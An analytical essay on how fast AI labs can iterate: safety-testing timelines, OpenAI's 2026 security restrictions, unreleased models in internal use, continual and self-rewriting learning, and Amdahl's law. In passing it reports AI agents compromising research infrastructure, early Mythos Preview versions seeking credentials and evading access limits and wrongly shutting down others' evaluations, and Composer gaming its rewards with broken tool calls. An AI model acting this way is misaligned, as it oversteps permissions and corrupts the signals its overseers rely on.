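| 40 minutes | 9 days | 7 hours | 40 minutes |
| 20 hours | 9 months | 8 days | 20 hours |
| 7 days | 6.5 years | 10 weeks | 7 days |

Adding machines shortens the test until every attempt runs on its own machine. After that, the test takes at least as long as a single attempt. Detecting a smaller improvement requires far more attempts, about 16,000 per model for a gap of one point, so a lab is likely to run out of machines long before it reaches that minimum. It may also run out of tasks, because somebody has to write and check each new one, and repeating a few tasks many times measures a model's performance on those tasks precisely but reveals little about its performance on others.

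How much a test slows the cycle depends on which loop it belongs to. A 20-hour test adds about 1% to a 90-day training run but nearly doubles a scaffold cycle that would otherwise take a day. If each test took a week, a scaffold loop would complete less than one round a week, even if an agent could write each change in minutes.

Labs can shorten the wait in several ways. AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. Faster models, such as Astra at 40 minutes, also finish their tests sooner. A lab can test checkpoints during training, so only the last comparison has to wait for the finished model.

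### Safety tests before release

OpenAI has said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company was giving some testers only days, down from months. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that labs and testers have disclosed. miclchen used an AI model to search for them and checked some of the results by hand. The disclosed periods fell sharply during 2024 and have since ranged from three working days to three weeks.

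| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Recruited experts | Recruitment began 7 months before release |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Recruited experts | About 2.5 months before release |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" by METR's account |
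| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The GPT-4 date is when OpenAI began recruiting testers, not when the testers got access, and many other tests have no published duration. A lab's own testing can also start earlier and last longer.

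*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers usually get days rather than weeks to test a model. More time would let them design tests for each model, find faults in their set-up and rerun the tests. It would also take up more of the lab's staff time and could delay the release. The European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks, which is longer than nearly all the recent periods in the table.

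When time is short, labs usually test less and release the model anyway. According to miclchen, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. A lab can also skip an outside tester. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports in September that OpenAI and Anthropic would not give AISI their new models to test.

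The US government's process is voluntary too. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary of a June 2026 order, describes a framework that gives the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. The order rules out using the framework to create a compulsory licence. Even the full 30 days would delay only the release, and the lab could still use the model for research during that time.

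Labs sometimes hold back a model. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) less than two months later, on 17 November, so withholding one version did not stop work on the next.

### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

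Restrictions on training and internal use can delay the cycle. OpenAI imposed several in the summer of 2026, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) shows what happened to the company's chips.

On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. This followed an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also stopped its leading models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided job by job which could resume.

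The computation used for reinforcement learning fell sharply because reinforcement learning often involves running code. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computation for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models went to testing the safety and security fixes.

On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have reached "Critical", the level in its safety rules for the most dangerous cyberattack abilities. It then required Astra to run in more secure research environments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that the company was delaying the release and that its staff had said testing was slower during the security work.

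In the following week, the chips allotted to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while those allotted to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall. If A is the number of chips Astra-class models had before and O is the number other models had, then

0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so O was about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models therefore went from about 25% of the chips to about 11%, while the total fell by only about 2%.

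Some restrictions lasted longer. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra jobs were waiting to move to the more secure environments. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research, and product work continued. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, just under four weeks after the finding about its cyberattack abilities.

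The company also added permanent checks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before most staff can use it as a coding agent. Both add directly to the cycle time, though OpenAI doesn't say how long either takes. Monitoring requires extra computation equal to about 20% of the computation being monitored. If both have to share a fixed number of chips, ten days of generating answers would take 12.

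The July shutdown of the container service reduced reinforcement learning as a whole because many models used that service. The August restrictions applied to only one class of models, and researchers moved most of the chips to other models, where work continued. The two-week pause was about as long as all of K2-Horizon's post-training, so the affected models may have missed a full round.

The figures cover only reinforcement learning, and the 59.2% fall covers a single week. They also count chips rather than measure research progress. Researchers may learn less from an experiment on a weaker model, and it does not produce the stronger model they were waiting for. But some results would carry over to Astra once its jobs resumed, so the delay to research was probably smaller than the fall in Astra's chips suggests. To slow research as a whole, a restriction would have to cover the other models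 and loops that could use the same chips.

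## Using unreleased models inside the lab

OpenAI's researchers were running experiments on Astra-class models at least 45 days before customers got GPT-6 Astra. A cycle ends when the lab's own staff start using a model, so measuring to the release date can overstate the cycle's length.

### From first checkpoint to release

An imaginary lab's timeline for one model might look like this:

1. On day 0, the lab starts the training run.
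2. On day 104, after 90 days of pretraining and two weeks of post-training, it has a checkpoint good enough to work with.
3. On day 105, after a one-day review, researchers start using that checkpoint.
4. On day 147, after more post-training and testing, the lab releases the finished model.

The effective cycle time runs from the start of work to the first internal use, so here it is 105 days rather than the 147 days to release. If staff use each model to help plan the next run, and start that run as soon as they have the model, seven cycles fit into 735 days, or about two years. If each run had to wait for the previous model's release, only five would fit. If each cycle multiplies research productivity by 1.5, seven cycles multiply it by about 17 and five by about 7.6.

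Release dates show the true spacing between models if the delay before release stays the same. If staff get a new model every 105 days and the lab releases each one 42 days later, releases are also 105 days apart. But if the lab holds the next model for 100 days instead of 42, its release comes 163 days after the previous one, and outsiders see a slowdown that didn't happen. A model that the lab never releases doesn't appear in the public record.

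Changes in release lag also affect published trends. Cotra and Denain plotted OpenAI's pretraining losses against release dates, and the steep part of their curve covers about nine months. If OpenAI had shortened its release lag by a month over that period, the same progress would have taken ten months. Loss would have fallen by 0.14 a year instead of 0.156, still more than six times the earlier rate.

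### Dates and lags

Claude Mythos Preview has the clearest dates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates staff access to the first early version to 24 February 2026, 42 days before the card appeared on 7 April. Even then, Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The next released model in 凤凰网's list, Fable 5, had the same pretraining loss as Mythos Preview and came out in June, more than three months after staff started using Mythos Preview.

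Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes wide internal use of Mythos Preview in research, model training and security. In March, before the announcement, the company surveyed its researchers about the model's effect on their output. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's unusually large improvement to causes other than AI speeding up the research. That fits the timeline, since most of the benefit from using a model should appear in its successors.

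In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff were using the unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. The risk report that disclosed Model 2 appeared on 14 August but covered the situation on 15 July, as thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, so staff had probably been using the model for at least a month before the public heard of it.

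The date when OpenAI's staff got Astra is less certain. OpenAI published a chart of its median researcher's daily spending on AI agents, and Willison (2026) noticed a steep rise starting in late July, from about $150 to $600. His best guess is that staff had just gained access to Astra, which would put the start of internal use roughly 40 days before release. But the chart values usage at public prices, so a switch to a more expensive model would raise the figure even if the amount of work stayed the same. The rise also began just as OpenAI was restricting its leading models after the July security incident, which weakens the guess.

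Anthropic's December data include three more internal models, from August, September and November. The August model could be Model 2, but that is also a guess. 凤凰网 gives only the months, which could be when training ended or when staff began using the models. It also reports that Kaplan confirmed that the model with the lowest loss, the November one, is the strongest Anthropic has deployed internally.

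| Model | Earliest known date inside the lab | First public date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Unknown | Released 5 February 2026 | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff use from 24 February | Limited release 7 April | 42 days |
| Model 2 | Staff use probably by 15 July | Disclosed 14 August, no plan to release | About 30 days or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | Experiments by 20 July, staff use unknown | Released 3 September | At least 45 days after the first known experiments |
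| Anthropic's September model | September | Disclosed 4 December, unreleased | Over two months |
| Anthropic's November model | November | Disclosed 4 December, unreleased | Days or weeks |

Losses and capability scores give another estimate of how far the internal models are ahead of the released ones. In November, OpenAI's internal model had a loss 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, which equals a little over two months of progress at the 2026 rate. Anthropic's November internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, while Fable 5.2, its best released model, scored 179.4. Anthropic's internal models had gained 10.5 points in the three months since August, so a lead of 6.9 points also equals about two months of progress. Both labs' internal models therefore seem to have been about two months ahead of their released ones, though a trend based on three models is rough, and loss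 and capability are different measures.

### Can a checkpoint help to finish its own run?

*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the coding model as OpenAI's first that was "instrumental in creating itself." OpenAI reports that the team used early versions to find bugs in the model's training, manage its deployment and interpret its test results. Researchers used Codex to watch the training run, track patterns over its course and build tools for comparing the new model's behaviour with that of older ones. Engineers used it to adapt the scaffold and to find the causes of display errors and slow responses.

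One researcher wanted to know how much more work the model was doing each time a tester gave it an instruction. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to count signs of progress, clarifying questions, and satisfied or annoyed replies, then ran them on all the session logs and reported the result.

These examples don't show how much the model contributed to its own development. Codex is also the name of a product that has used several models, so an older model may have done some of the work. OpenAI gives no dates for the early versions and doesn't say whether any were taken partway through pretraining. Most of the jobs it lists involve running, testing and packaging a model rather than designing one.

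A half-trained model can influence the rest of its own training, but it can't change the tokenizer its run began with or the text it has already learned from. To use it, the lab would have to post-train a copy while the main run continued.

The half-trained copy could still be quite capable. In the earlier scaling-law example, each tenfold increase in computation removed a fifth of the removable loss. After half the computation, the removable loss would be about 7% above its final value. If the previous model had used a tenth of the new run's computation, its removable loss would be 25% above that final value. The half-trained copy would therefore already have made 72% of the improvement in loss between the previous model and the finished one.

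The time saved would probably be small. If the lab makes the copy on day 45 of a 90-day run and post-trains it for nine days, 36 days of pretraining remain. Suppose breakdowns would delay the whole run by nine days, spread evenly. A copy that halves the remaining 3.6 days of delay saves 1.8 days. If the lab's previous model could have cut that delay by a third, the copy saves only 0.6 days more, and the lab has to pay for the additional post-training.

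Finished models can already do much of this work. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to one debugging setting in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken two or three days. Axios reports that other models played a significant part in supervising Astra's training (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI found that its researchers' use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs grew notably between January and August 2026, while high-level planning remained a tiny share of use.

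Early versions of a model can also cause delays. When an Anthropic researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop a single evaluation, it shut down every similar evaluation on the system, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful.

A checkpoint is more useful once pretraining is over, because it can then write practice tasks for its own reinforcement learning, look for faulty environments and help test the scaffold it will run in. This work can improve the finished model within days or weeks. Any changes it suggests to the architecture or pretraining data have to wait for the next run.

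### What holds internal use back

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. It delayed internal use of Mythos Preview by 24 hours so that a small group could check whether the model might act against the company from inside its systems. The group ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. In one, the model responded to a week's worth of prompts that staff had given to coding agents.

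The reviewers found no sign of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. For example, early versions searched for login credentials they hadn't been given and tried to get around access limits. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents and changed the model's training several times in response. The company concluded that the 24-hour limit had encouraged testers to look for the most blatant failures, and that the tests had not included enough long tasks.

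Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models and to rehearse it on earlier snapshots. Rehearsals can overlap with training, so they needn't lengthen the cycle. A one-day review adds about 1% to the imaginary lab's 105-day cycle. 凤凰网 reports that Amodei has proposed a stronger measure, a cooling-off period in which a lab would keep a newly trained model out of capabilities research for some days. A ten-day cooling-off period would lengthen the cycle by nearly 10%, while delaying only the public release by ten days would leave it unchanged.

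Security measures can restrict access too. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and isolated the model more strictly, in addition to requiring alignment tests before internal use. A lab can also withdraw access. According to a letter from members of the US Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, OpenAI quarantined the internal research model at the centre of its security incident.

Running the models is expensive as well. By mid-August, the 10% of OpenAI's research staff who used AI most were each using more than $7,000 of it a day at public prices. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 146 chips running around the clock for each person. The true cost is probably lower because public prices normally include a profit, but the chips they use could otherwise run experiments. A new model therefore has to be useful enough to justify the expense. Anthropic's Model 1 was broadly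 similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and the company didn't expect to deploy it widely even among its own staff.

### What outsiders can see

Anthropic publishes a system card each time it releases a model, so a model it doesn't release may not get one. Its risk reports also cover internal models, but they come out only every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Suppose staff start using a model just after one report's cutoff date. If the next report's cutoff is six months later and the report is published a month after that, the public learns of the model after about 210 days. The imaginary lab could complete two full cycles in that time.

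Some outside reviewers see more than the public does. In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot risk report and showed METR the passages it had removed from the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 report, used unpublished results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating the company's research.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send a state agency summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, and an internal model could also fall below that threshold. 凤凰网 reports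 that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵.

Other disclosures are voluntary. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee its actions, and how they divide their computing power. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Both companies have promised to host independent evaluators, who could test unreleased models.

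None of Anthropic's three measures would reveal the effective cycle time. A lab would have to publish when it started work on each model and when its researchers first used it. Anthropic has published when its researchers first used Mythos Preview, but not when it started work on the model.

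## Models that keep learning while in use

Once a lab's staff start using a new model, its weights normally stay fixed until the next version replaces it. Correcting a mistake does not change the weights, so a researcher may have to correct the same mistake again days later. If the model could learn from its own work, some improvements would not have to wait for the next training run.

In continual learning, a model's weights keep changing as new experience arrives, and the changes persist. Test-time learning changes the weights for the task at hand, and the developer usually discards those changes afterwards.

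Suppose a coding agent has to use an unfamiliar software library. It can reason for longer, but that reasoning doesn't carry over to the next session. It can save a note for later sessions, which changes the scaffold but not the weights. Or the software running it can train its weights on the library's manual, so that it can use the library without reading the manual or a note.

### A model that writes its own lessons

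*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, an MIT method in which a model writes its own training data. The team used it to teach facts from short passages to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights.

1. The model reads a passage and writes five sets of statements that follow from it.
2. The software fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each set. To save work, it trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones alone.
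3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The software finds the set that produced the best copy and fine-tunes the model to write more sets like it.

Zweiger and colleagues call each set a self-edit. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) uses the term for any program a system uses to change itself, including its scaffold, but notes that SEAL limits self-edits to training data and training settings.

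The table shows how many questions the model answered correctly after two rounds of 50 passages each, along with several comparisons.

| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the untrained model's statements | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's statements | 46.3% | 39.4% |
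| The passage and the SEAL model's statements | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. The rise from 39.7% to 47.0% came from the model writing better lessons, so SEAL made it better at updating itself. Most of the scaffold searches could not show this kind of improvement. But the improvement slowed after the second round. The loop also uses a lot of compute for its size, since the software has to fine-tune and test a copy of the model for every self-edit, which takes 30 to 45 seconds.

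### Learning for a single problem

An ordinary model uses the same weights for every input. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) explains test-time training, in which the software starts from the ordinary weights for each new input, trains them on that input and then makes its prediction. Since the input comes without an answer, the training uses a substitute task, such as reconstructing part of the input.

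Some open research problems offer a better training signal, because a program can score any proposed solution. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used such scores to train gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on one problem at a time. At each of 50 steps, the model wrote 512 solutions, usually by building on promising earlier ones. Reinforcement learning adjusted the model's weights before the next step.

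Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one record-breaking solution. Their method, TTT-Discover, therefore maximises

J = log E[e^(βR)]

R is the score of an attempt, E is the average over attempts, and β sets how much weight the best attempts get. Suppose one approach always scores 0.8, while another scores 1 on a tenth of attempts and 0 on the rest. The first has the higher average, 0.8 against 0.1. But when β is 20, J is 16 for the first and 17.7 for the second, so training favours the risky approach.

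TTT-Discover lowered the best known bound for Paul Erdős's minimum overlap problem from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also wrote a kernel that ran in 2,198 microseconds on an Nvidia A100 chip, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry in a competition. A run cost about $500.

The solution remains usable after the run, but the learning was not meant to transfer to other problems, and the next problem starts from the original weights. A solution such as a faster kernel can speed up later training, as AlphaEvolve's did. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reduces the amount of training by updating only a small model that suggests changes to a larger, fixed one.

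### Weights that change at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, 2025) treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. A standard transformer has only the two extremes of speed. Its attention mechanism takes in every new token immediately but loses it when the text ends, and the layers that hold its long-term knowledge stop changing after training.

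The Hope design adds layers that update at intermediate speeds. One block of weights might update every 512 tokens and another every 2,048. Each block adds up its corrections between updates and then applies them together. If a fast block overwrites something useful, a slower one may still hold it.

A Hope model with 1.3 billion weights averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a standard transformer trained on the same amount of text. In another experiment, models had to learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very few speakers, one after the other. An ordinary model scored much lower than when it learned each language separately. A version with three extra memory levels almost matched those separate scores.

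These are small models, and Behrouz and colleagues say that forgetting is not "solved" in general. They also note that a model loses what it learns at test time once the text it was reading is gone, unless something transfers it to a level that updates more slowly.

### A model that edits its own weights

In late 2026, Fan, He and colleagues tried having a model change its weights without any training, which they call self-rewriting (*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*). They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, sessions of up to three hours to work on a copy of itself.

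1. The model sees how it did on practice problems in mathematics, including which answers never finished.
2. It inspects its weights and internal activity, then writes code that changes some of the weights.
3. The edited and unedited versions answer the same practice problems, and the model keeps, revises or drops the edit.
4. The software tests the final edit on 256 problems that the model could not see during the session. The model then submits the edit or withdraws it.

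The original model solved 57.2% of 490 new problems. Five of the first eight sessions ended without a submitted edit, and the other three produced versions that solved 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. The best edit, which raised the score by 6.6 points, added 0.5 to one setting in each of 48 layers. According to the model's explanation, this makes those layers forget earlier text faster.

The eight sessions were separate attempts that did not build on one another. Each started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before. The scores happened to rise in order, but the sessions differed only in their random seeds, and the check before submission compared each edit with the original model instead of the version then in use. Three different scores would rise in order by chance one time in six.

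Most of the gain also seems to come from reducing one fault, which was running out of tokens while answering. This happened on 33.6% of the original model's answers, in one case after it repeated the same sentence 549 times, and the best edit cut that share to 26.1%. Smaller models in the same family did badly with the same tools. The model with 2 billion weights made no edits, and the models with 4 and 9 billion weights broke the copies they edited.

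### Would the slow loop disappear?

Fan and colleagues regard the separation between training and use as a limit of current tools, and Behrouz and colleagues see no clear boundary between the two. One could argue from this that learning in use could remove the distinction between fast and slow improvement loops. A model would improve a little with every task, the improvements would build up across thousands of copies, and they would eventually provide what a new pretraining run provides now. This would work only if updates accumulate, old skills survive them, copies can share what they learn, and small updates can replace pretraining.

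Updates accumulate in ordinary reinforcement learning, as R1-Zero's 650 rounds showed, but it is less clear that a model can build on edits it chooses itself. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a model of 0.8 billion weights, using each edited version to propose the next edit. The best run on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised the model's score from 11.8% to 62.2%. On the harder MATH500, the best run went from 7.0% to 32.2%.

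Those were the best of many runs. Ling and colleagues also chose some runs in advance to see how an ordinary one would do. Of three that continued from already improved MATH500 models, one gained three points over eight more rounds, one ended where it began and one fell from 28.4% to 23.4%. The model didn't become a better editor either. A frozen copy of the original model proposed edits about as well, and with the same budget, random edits matched the model's own on GSM8K, though not on MATH500. The explanations attached to accepted edits weren't always relevant, and one was only "The cost of one chair is $11."

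Weak tests were part of the problem. In one version of the loop, an edit had to gain at least one correct answer over two batches of 32 questions without losing any on either batch. At 12% accuracy, an edit with no effect would pass about 30% of the time by luck. In more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit, the model got worse on separate questions.

Updates based on real use can be steadier. Cursor trains its coding model Composer with reinforcement learning on users' interactions and produces a new checkpoint every five hours. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's post, users kept 2.28% more of Composer 1.5's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies as a result. These modest gains were measured in real work instead of on a benchmark.

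A model that keeps learning can lose old skills. When Zweiger and colleagues updated one SEAL model on a series of passages, its scores on the earlier passages gradually declined, though they did not collapse. The method included no protection against forgetting. Replaying old data or distilling from an earlier version would help, but either would add work to every update. Small losses also add up when updates are frequent. A checkpoint every five hours means 432 in 90 days. If each erased 0.1% of what remained of a rarely used skill, about 35% of the skill would be gone by the end.

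Behrouz and colleagues think forgetting follows from compression, because a network of limited size has to lose some old information to make room for new. Slower layers reduce forgetting. Updating the slowest layer more often makes it more adaptable, but in their tests, models that did this performed worse on long texts.

The SEAL table gives a rough measure of how much of the gain remains when passages share one model. Training added 14.3 points when each passage had its own copy of the model, and 11.1 points, or 78% as much, when one model learned 200 passages together. Zweiger and colleagues suspect that the updates interfered with one another. When the model trained on statements from GPT-4.1, only about half of the gain remained.

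That experiment combined training data, which is easier than combining weights that have already diverged. Cursor also pools experience and trains one model on it. The five specialists that the K2 Team merged all came from one lab's planned training. Thousands of copies that had each learned for weeks from different users would be much harder to merge. Even the benefits of successful edits may not be additive. The two best self-rewriting edits change different weights, so a lab could apply both to one model, but both work by reducing unfinished answers, so their benefits would probably overlap.

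The weakest part of the argument is the claim that small updates could replace pretraining. One TTT-Discover run generates roughly 410 million tokens, about one 37,000th of the text in K2-Horizon's pretraining. A popular product could collect far more, but learning from 15 trillion tokens takes about as many operations in a year of small updates as in one long run. With small updates, though, the model stays useful and gets somewhat better during training.

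Fast learning also depends on pretraining. Behrouz and colleagues note that a model adapts poorly to new text if its slowest level is badly trained, and only the largest model could improve through self-rewriting. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same Moonshot AI base model as Composer 2, and frequent updates can't give that model a new tokenizer or a redesigned architecture.

### Cycle time without versions

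When a model changes every few hours, there is no obvious boundary between versions. Cycle time then becomes the lag from when an experience or idea becomes available until a model whose weights reflect it is used for research. This lag depends on the type of change. A lesson from a failed experiment might reach the weights in five hours, while a new architecture would still take months.

A short lag can hide slow progress. If each five-hour update made a model 0.1% more productive, and every gain lasted, its productivity would double in

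5 hours / log₂(1.001) ≈ 3,470 hours

or about 144 days. The imaginary lab that gained 50% from each 90-day run had a doubling time of 154 days. The continual learner's cycle is 432 times shorter, yet it improves at nearly the same pace.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

A test result describes the weights that were tested. At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor would produce about 134 checkpoints during the 20 business days of testing in the European Union's code of practice, so the tested model would no longer be in use when testing ended.

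A model that learns while in use can change in important ways after it is tested. daily.dev reports that Composer learned to produce broken tool calls to avoid negative scores, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Testing the starting checkpoint could not have revealed these habits, because the model picked them up later from its users. Test-time learning creates the same problem within a single task, since TTT-Discover's weights after 50 steps differ from those a tester would have examined beforehand.

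A developer can run a short set of tests on every checkpoint and return to an earlier one if the results are bad. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* reports that Cursor runs such tests on every checkpoint. A loss of 0.1% per update is far too small for short tests to detect, so comparing each checkpoint only with the one before misses slow drift. The developer also needs to compare the current model with a fixed older one. Outside testers could also examine the learning process by letting a copy of the model learn from realistic or deliberately harmful experience and then testing it.

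Fan and colleagues want a person to confirm each new version a model makes of itself, after the version has been tested for safety and performance. A model that produced a checkpoint every five hours would require about 34 decisions a week. If each review took two days and the next update had to wait for it, the review would take up most of the cycle.

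## Amdahl's law and the speed of the whole cycle

If a five-hour update has to wait for a two-day review, the cycle takes 53 hours, and making the update ten times faster only brings it down to 48.5. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this kind of limit in 1967. He was writing about computers with many processors, which can't speed up the parts of a program that have to run in sequence. If a share p of the time becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

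1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a lab takes 180 days to produce a model: 90 for research and engineering, 60 for training and 30 for evaluation. Research and engineering take half the time, so p is 0.5. If AI makes that stage ten times faster, it takes nine days, and the whole cycle takes 99 days instead of 180, which is 1.8 times faster. If research took no time at all, the cycle would still take 90 days, so the overall speedup can't exceed 2.

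### Overlapping the stages

The lab can start on the next model before it finishes the current one. It can plan the next model while the current one trains, and train it while testing the current one. If each stage handles one model at a time, the longest stage determines how often a new model appears.

| Speed of research | Research stage | Time to produce one model | Overall speedup | Interval between models, with overlap |
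|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90 days | 180 days | 1 | 90 days |
| 1.5 times | 60 days | 150 days | 1.2 | 60 days |
| 2 times | 45 days | 135 days | 1.3 | 60 days |
| 10 times | 9 days | 99 days | 1.8 | 60 days |
| Infinite | 0 days | 90 days | 2 | 60 days |

Once research is 1.5 times faster, training becomes the longest stage, and speeding up research further doesn't make new models arrive more often. Even with research ten times faster, a new model arrives every 60 days, and each one still takes 99 days from start to finish.

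Overlapping can also slow the feedback from one model to the next. If training runs follow one another without a gap, they start on days 9, 69 and 129. The first model finishes its evaluation on day 99, too late to help plan the second run but in time for the third. This feedback loop takes 120 days, compared with 99 days without overlap.

The lab could instead let its staff use each model after a one-day check, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and do the rest of the evaluation during the next run. Nine days of research, 60 of training and one of checking make a 70-day cycle in which every model helps develop its successor. This is 2.6 times as fast as the original cycle, and it exceeds the limit of 2 because most of the evaluation no longer delays the next cycle.

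### Fast loops inside the slow one

While a base model trains, the lab can keep improving its current model. Suppose three rounds of post-training each make that model 10% more productive at research, and scaffold changes add another 20%. Together they make it about 1.6 times as productive (1.1³ × 1.2). If the base model itself was 1.5 times as productive as its predecessor, the total gain over the long cycle is about 2.4 times.

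These gains can shorten the next cycle only if they arrive before its research stage ends, and the time they save depends on how long that stage is. Making research 1.6 times faster saves 34 days of a 180-day cycle if research takes 90 of those days, but a little over three days of a 99-day cycle if research takes nine.

At that point, a faster training program shortens the cycle more than a faster researcher does. Cutting training time by 20% saves 12 days of the 99-day cycle. Fast loops can therefore still shorten the slow one if they find improvements to training or evaluation.

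### Where the law's assumptions fail

Amdahl's law treats the other stages as fixed. In the 99-day cycle, training takes 61% of the time, up from a third, so the lab has a stronger reason to shorten it. If more chips cut training to 20 days and more machines cut evaluation to 10, the cycle takes 39 days and is 4.6 times as fast as it was originally. Training's share can also fall, for example if more capable models need longer tests.

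The law also assumes a fixed amount of work. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with faster computers often take on larger problems instead of finishing the same ones sooner. A lab could do the same. With overlapping stages, its researchers have 60 days between training runs. Working ten times as fast as before, they can do research for each model that would once have taken them 600 days, up from 90 days' worth before.

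How much that helps depends on how quickly the returns to research diminish. If the gain from each model grew with the square root of the research behind it, each gain would be about 2.6 times as large. Models would also arrive every 60 days instead of every 90, so progress would be nearly four times as fast. The calculation with a limit of 2 counts only the time saved, not any increase in what each cycle achieves.

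Finally, the law assumes that fast work can't replace slow work, but in AI research some replacement is clearly possible. A researcher with more time can find a bug before a run starts, stop a hopeless run early, or design a smaller experiment that answers the same question. If a third of a lab's experimental computation goes to runs spoiled by avoidable mistakes, preventing all of them gives it 1.5 times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Once those mistakes are eliminated, preventing mistakes can't save any more computation, and the other ways of saving it have their own limits.

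### Labour in place of computation

Economists measure this kind of replacement by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The table assumes that labour and computation for experiments start out equally important, and that computation then stays fixed.

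| σ | Research output with 10 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time | 1 time |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | None |
| 2 | 4.3 times | None |

Whitfill and Wu's two 2025 estimates fall at opposite ends of this range, with σ above 1 when they counted raw operations and close to zero when they counted near-frontier experiments.

Labs work on some ideas that small tests can settle and others that need near-full-scale runs, so the true value is probably between the two.

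### What the labs measure

The labs' own figures mostly measure labour productivity. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The company thinks both figures overstate the real gain.

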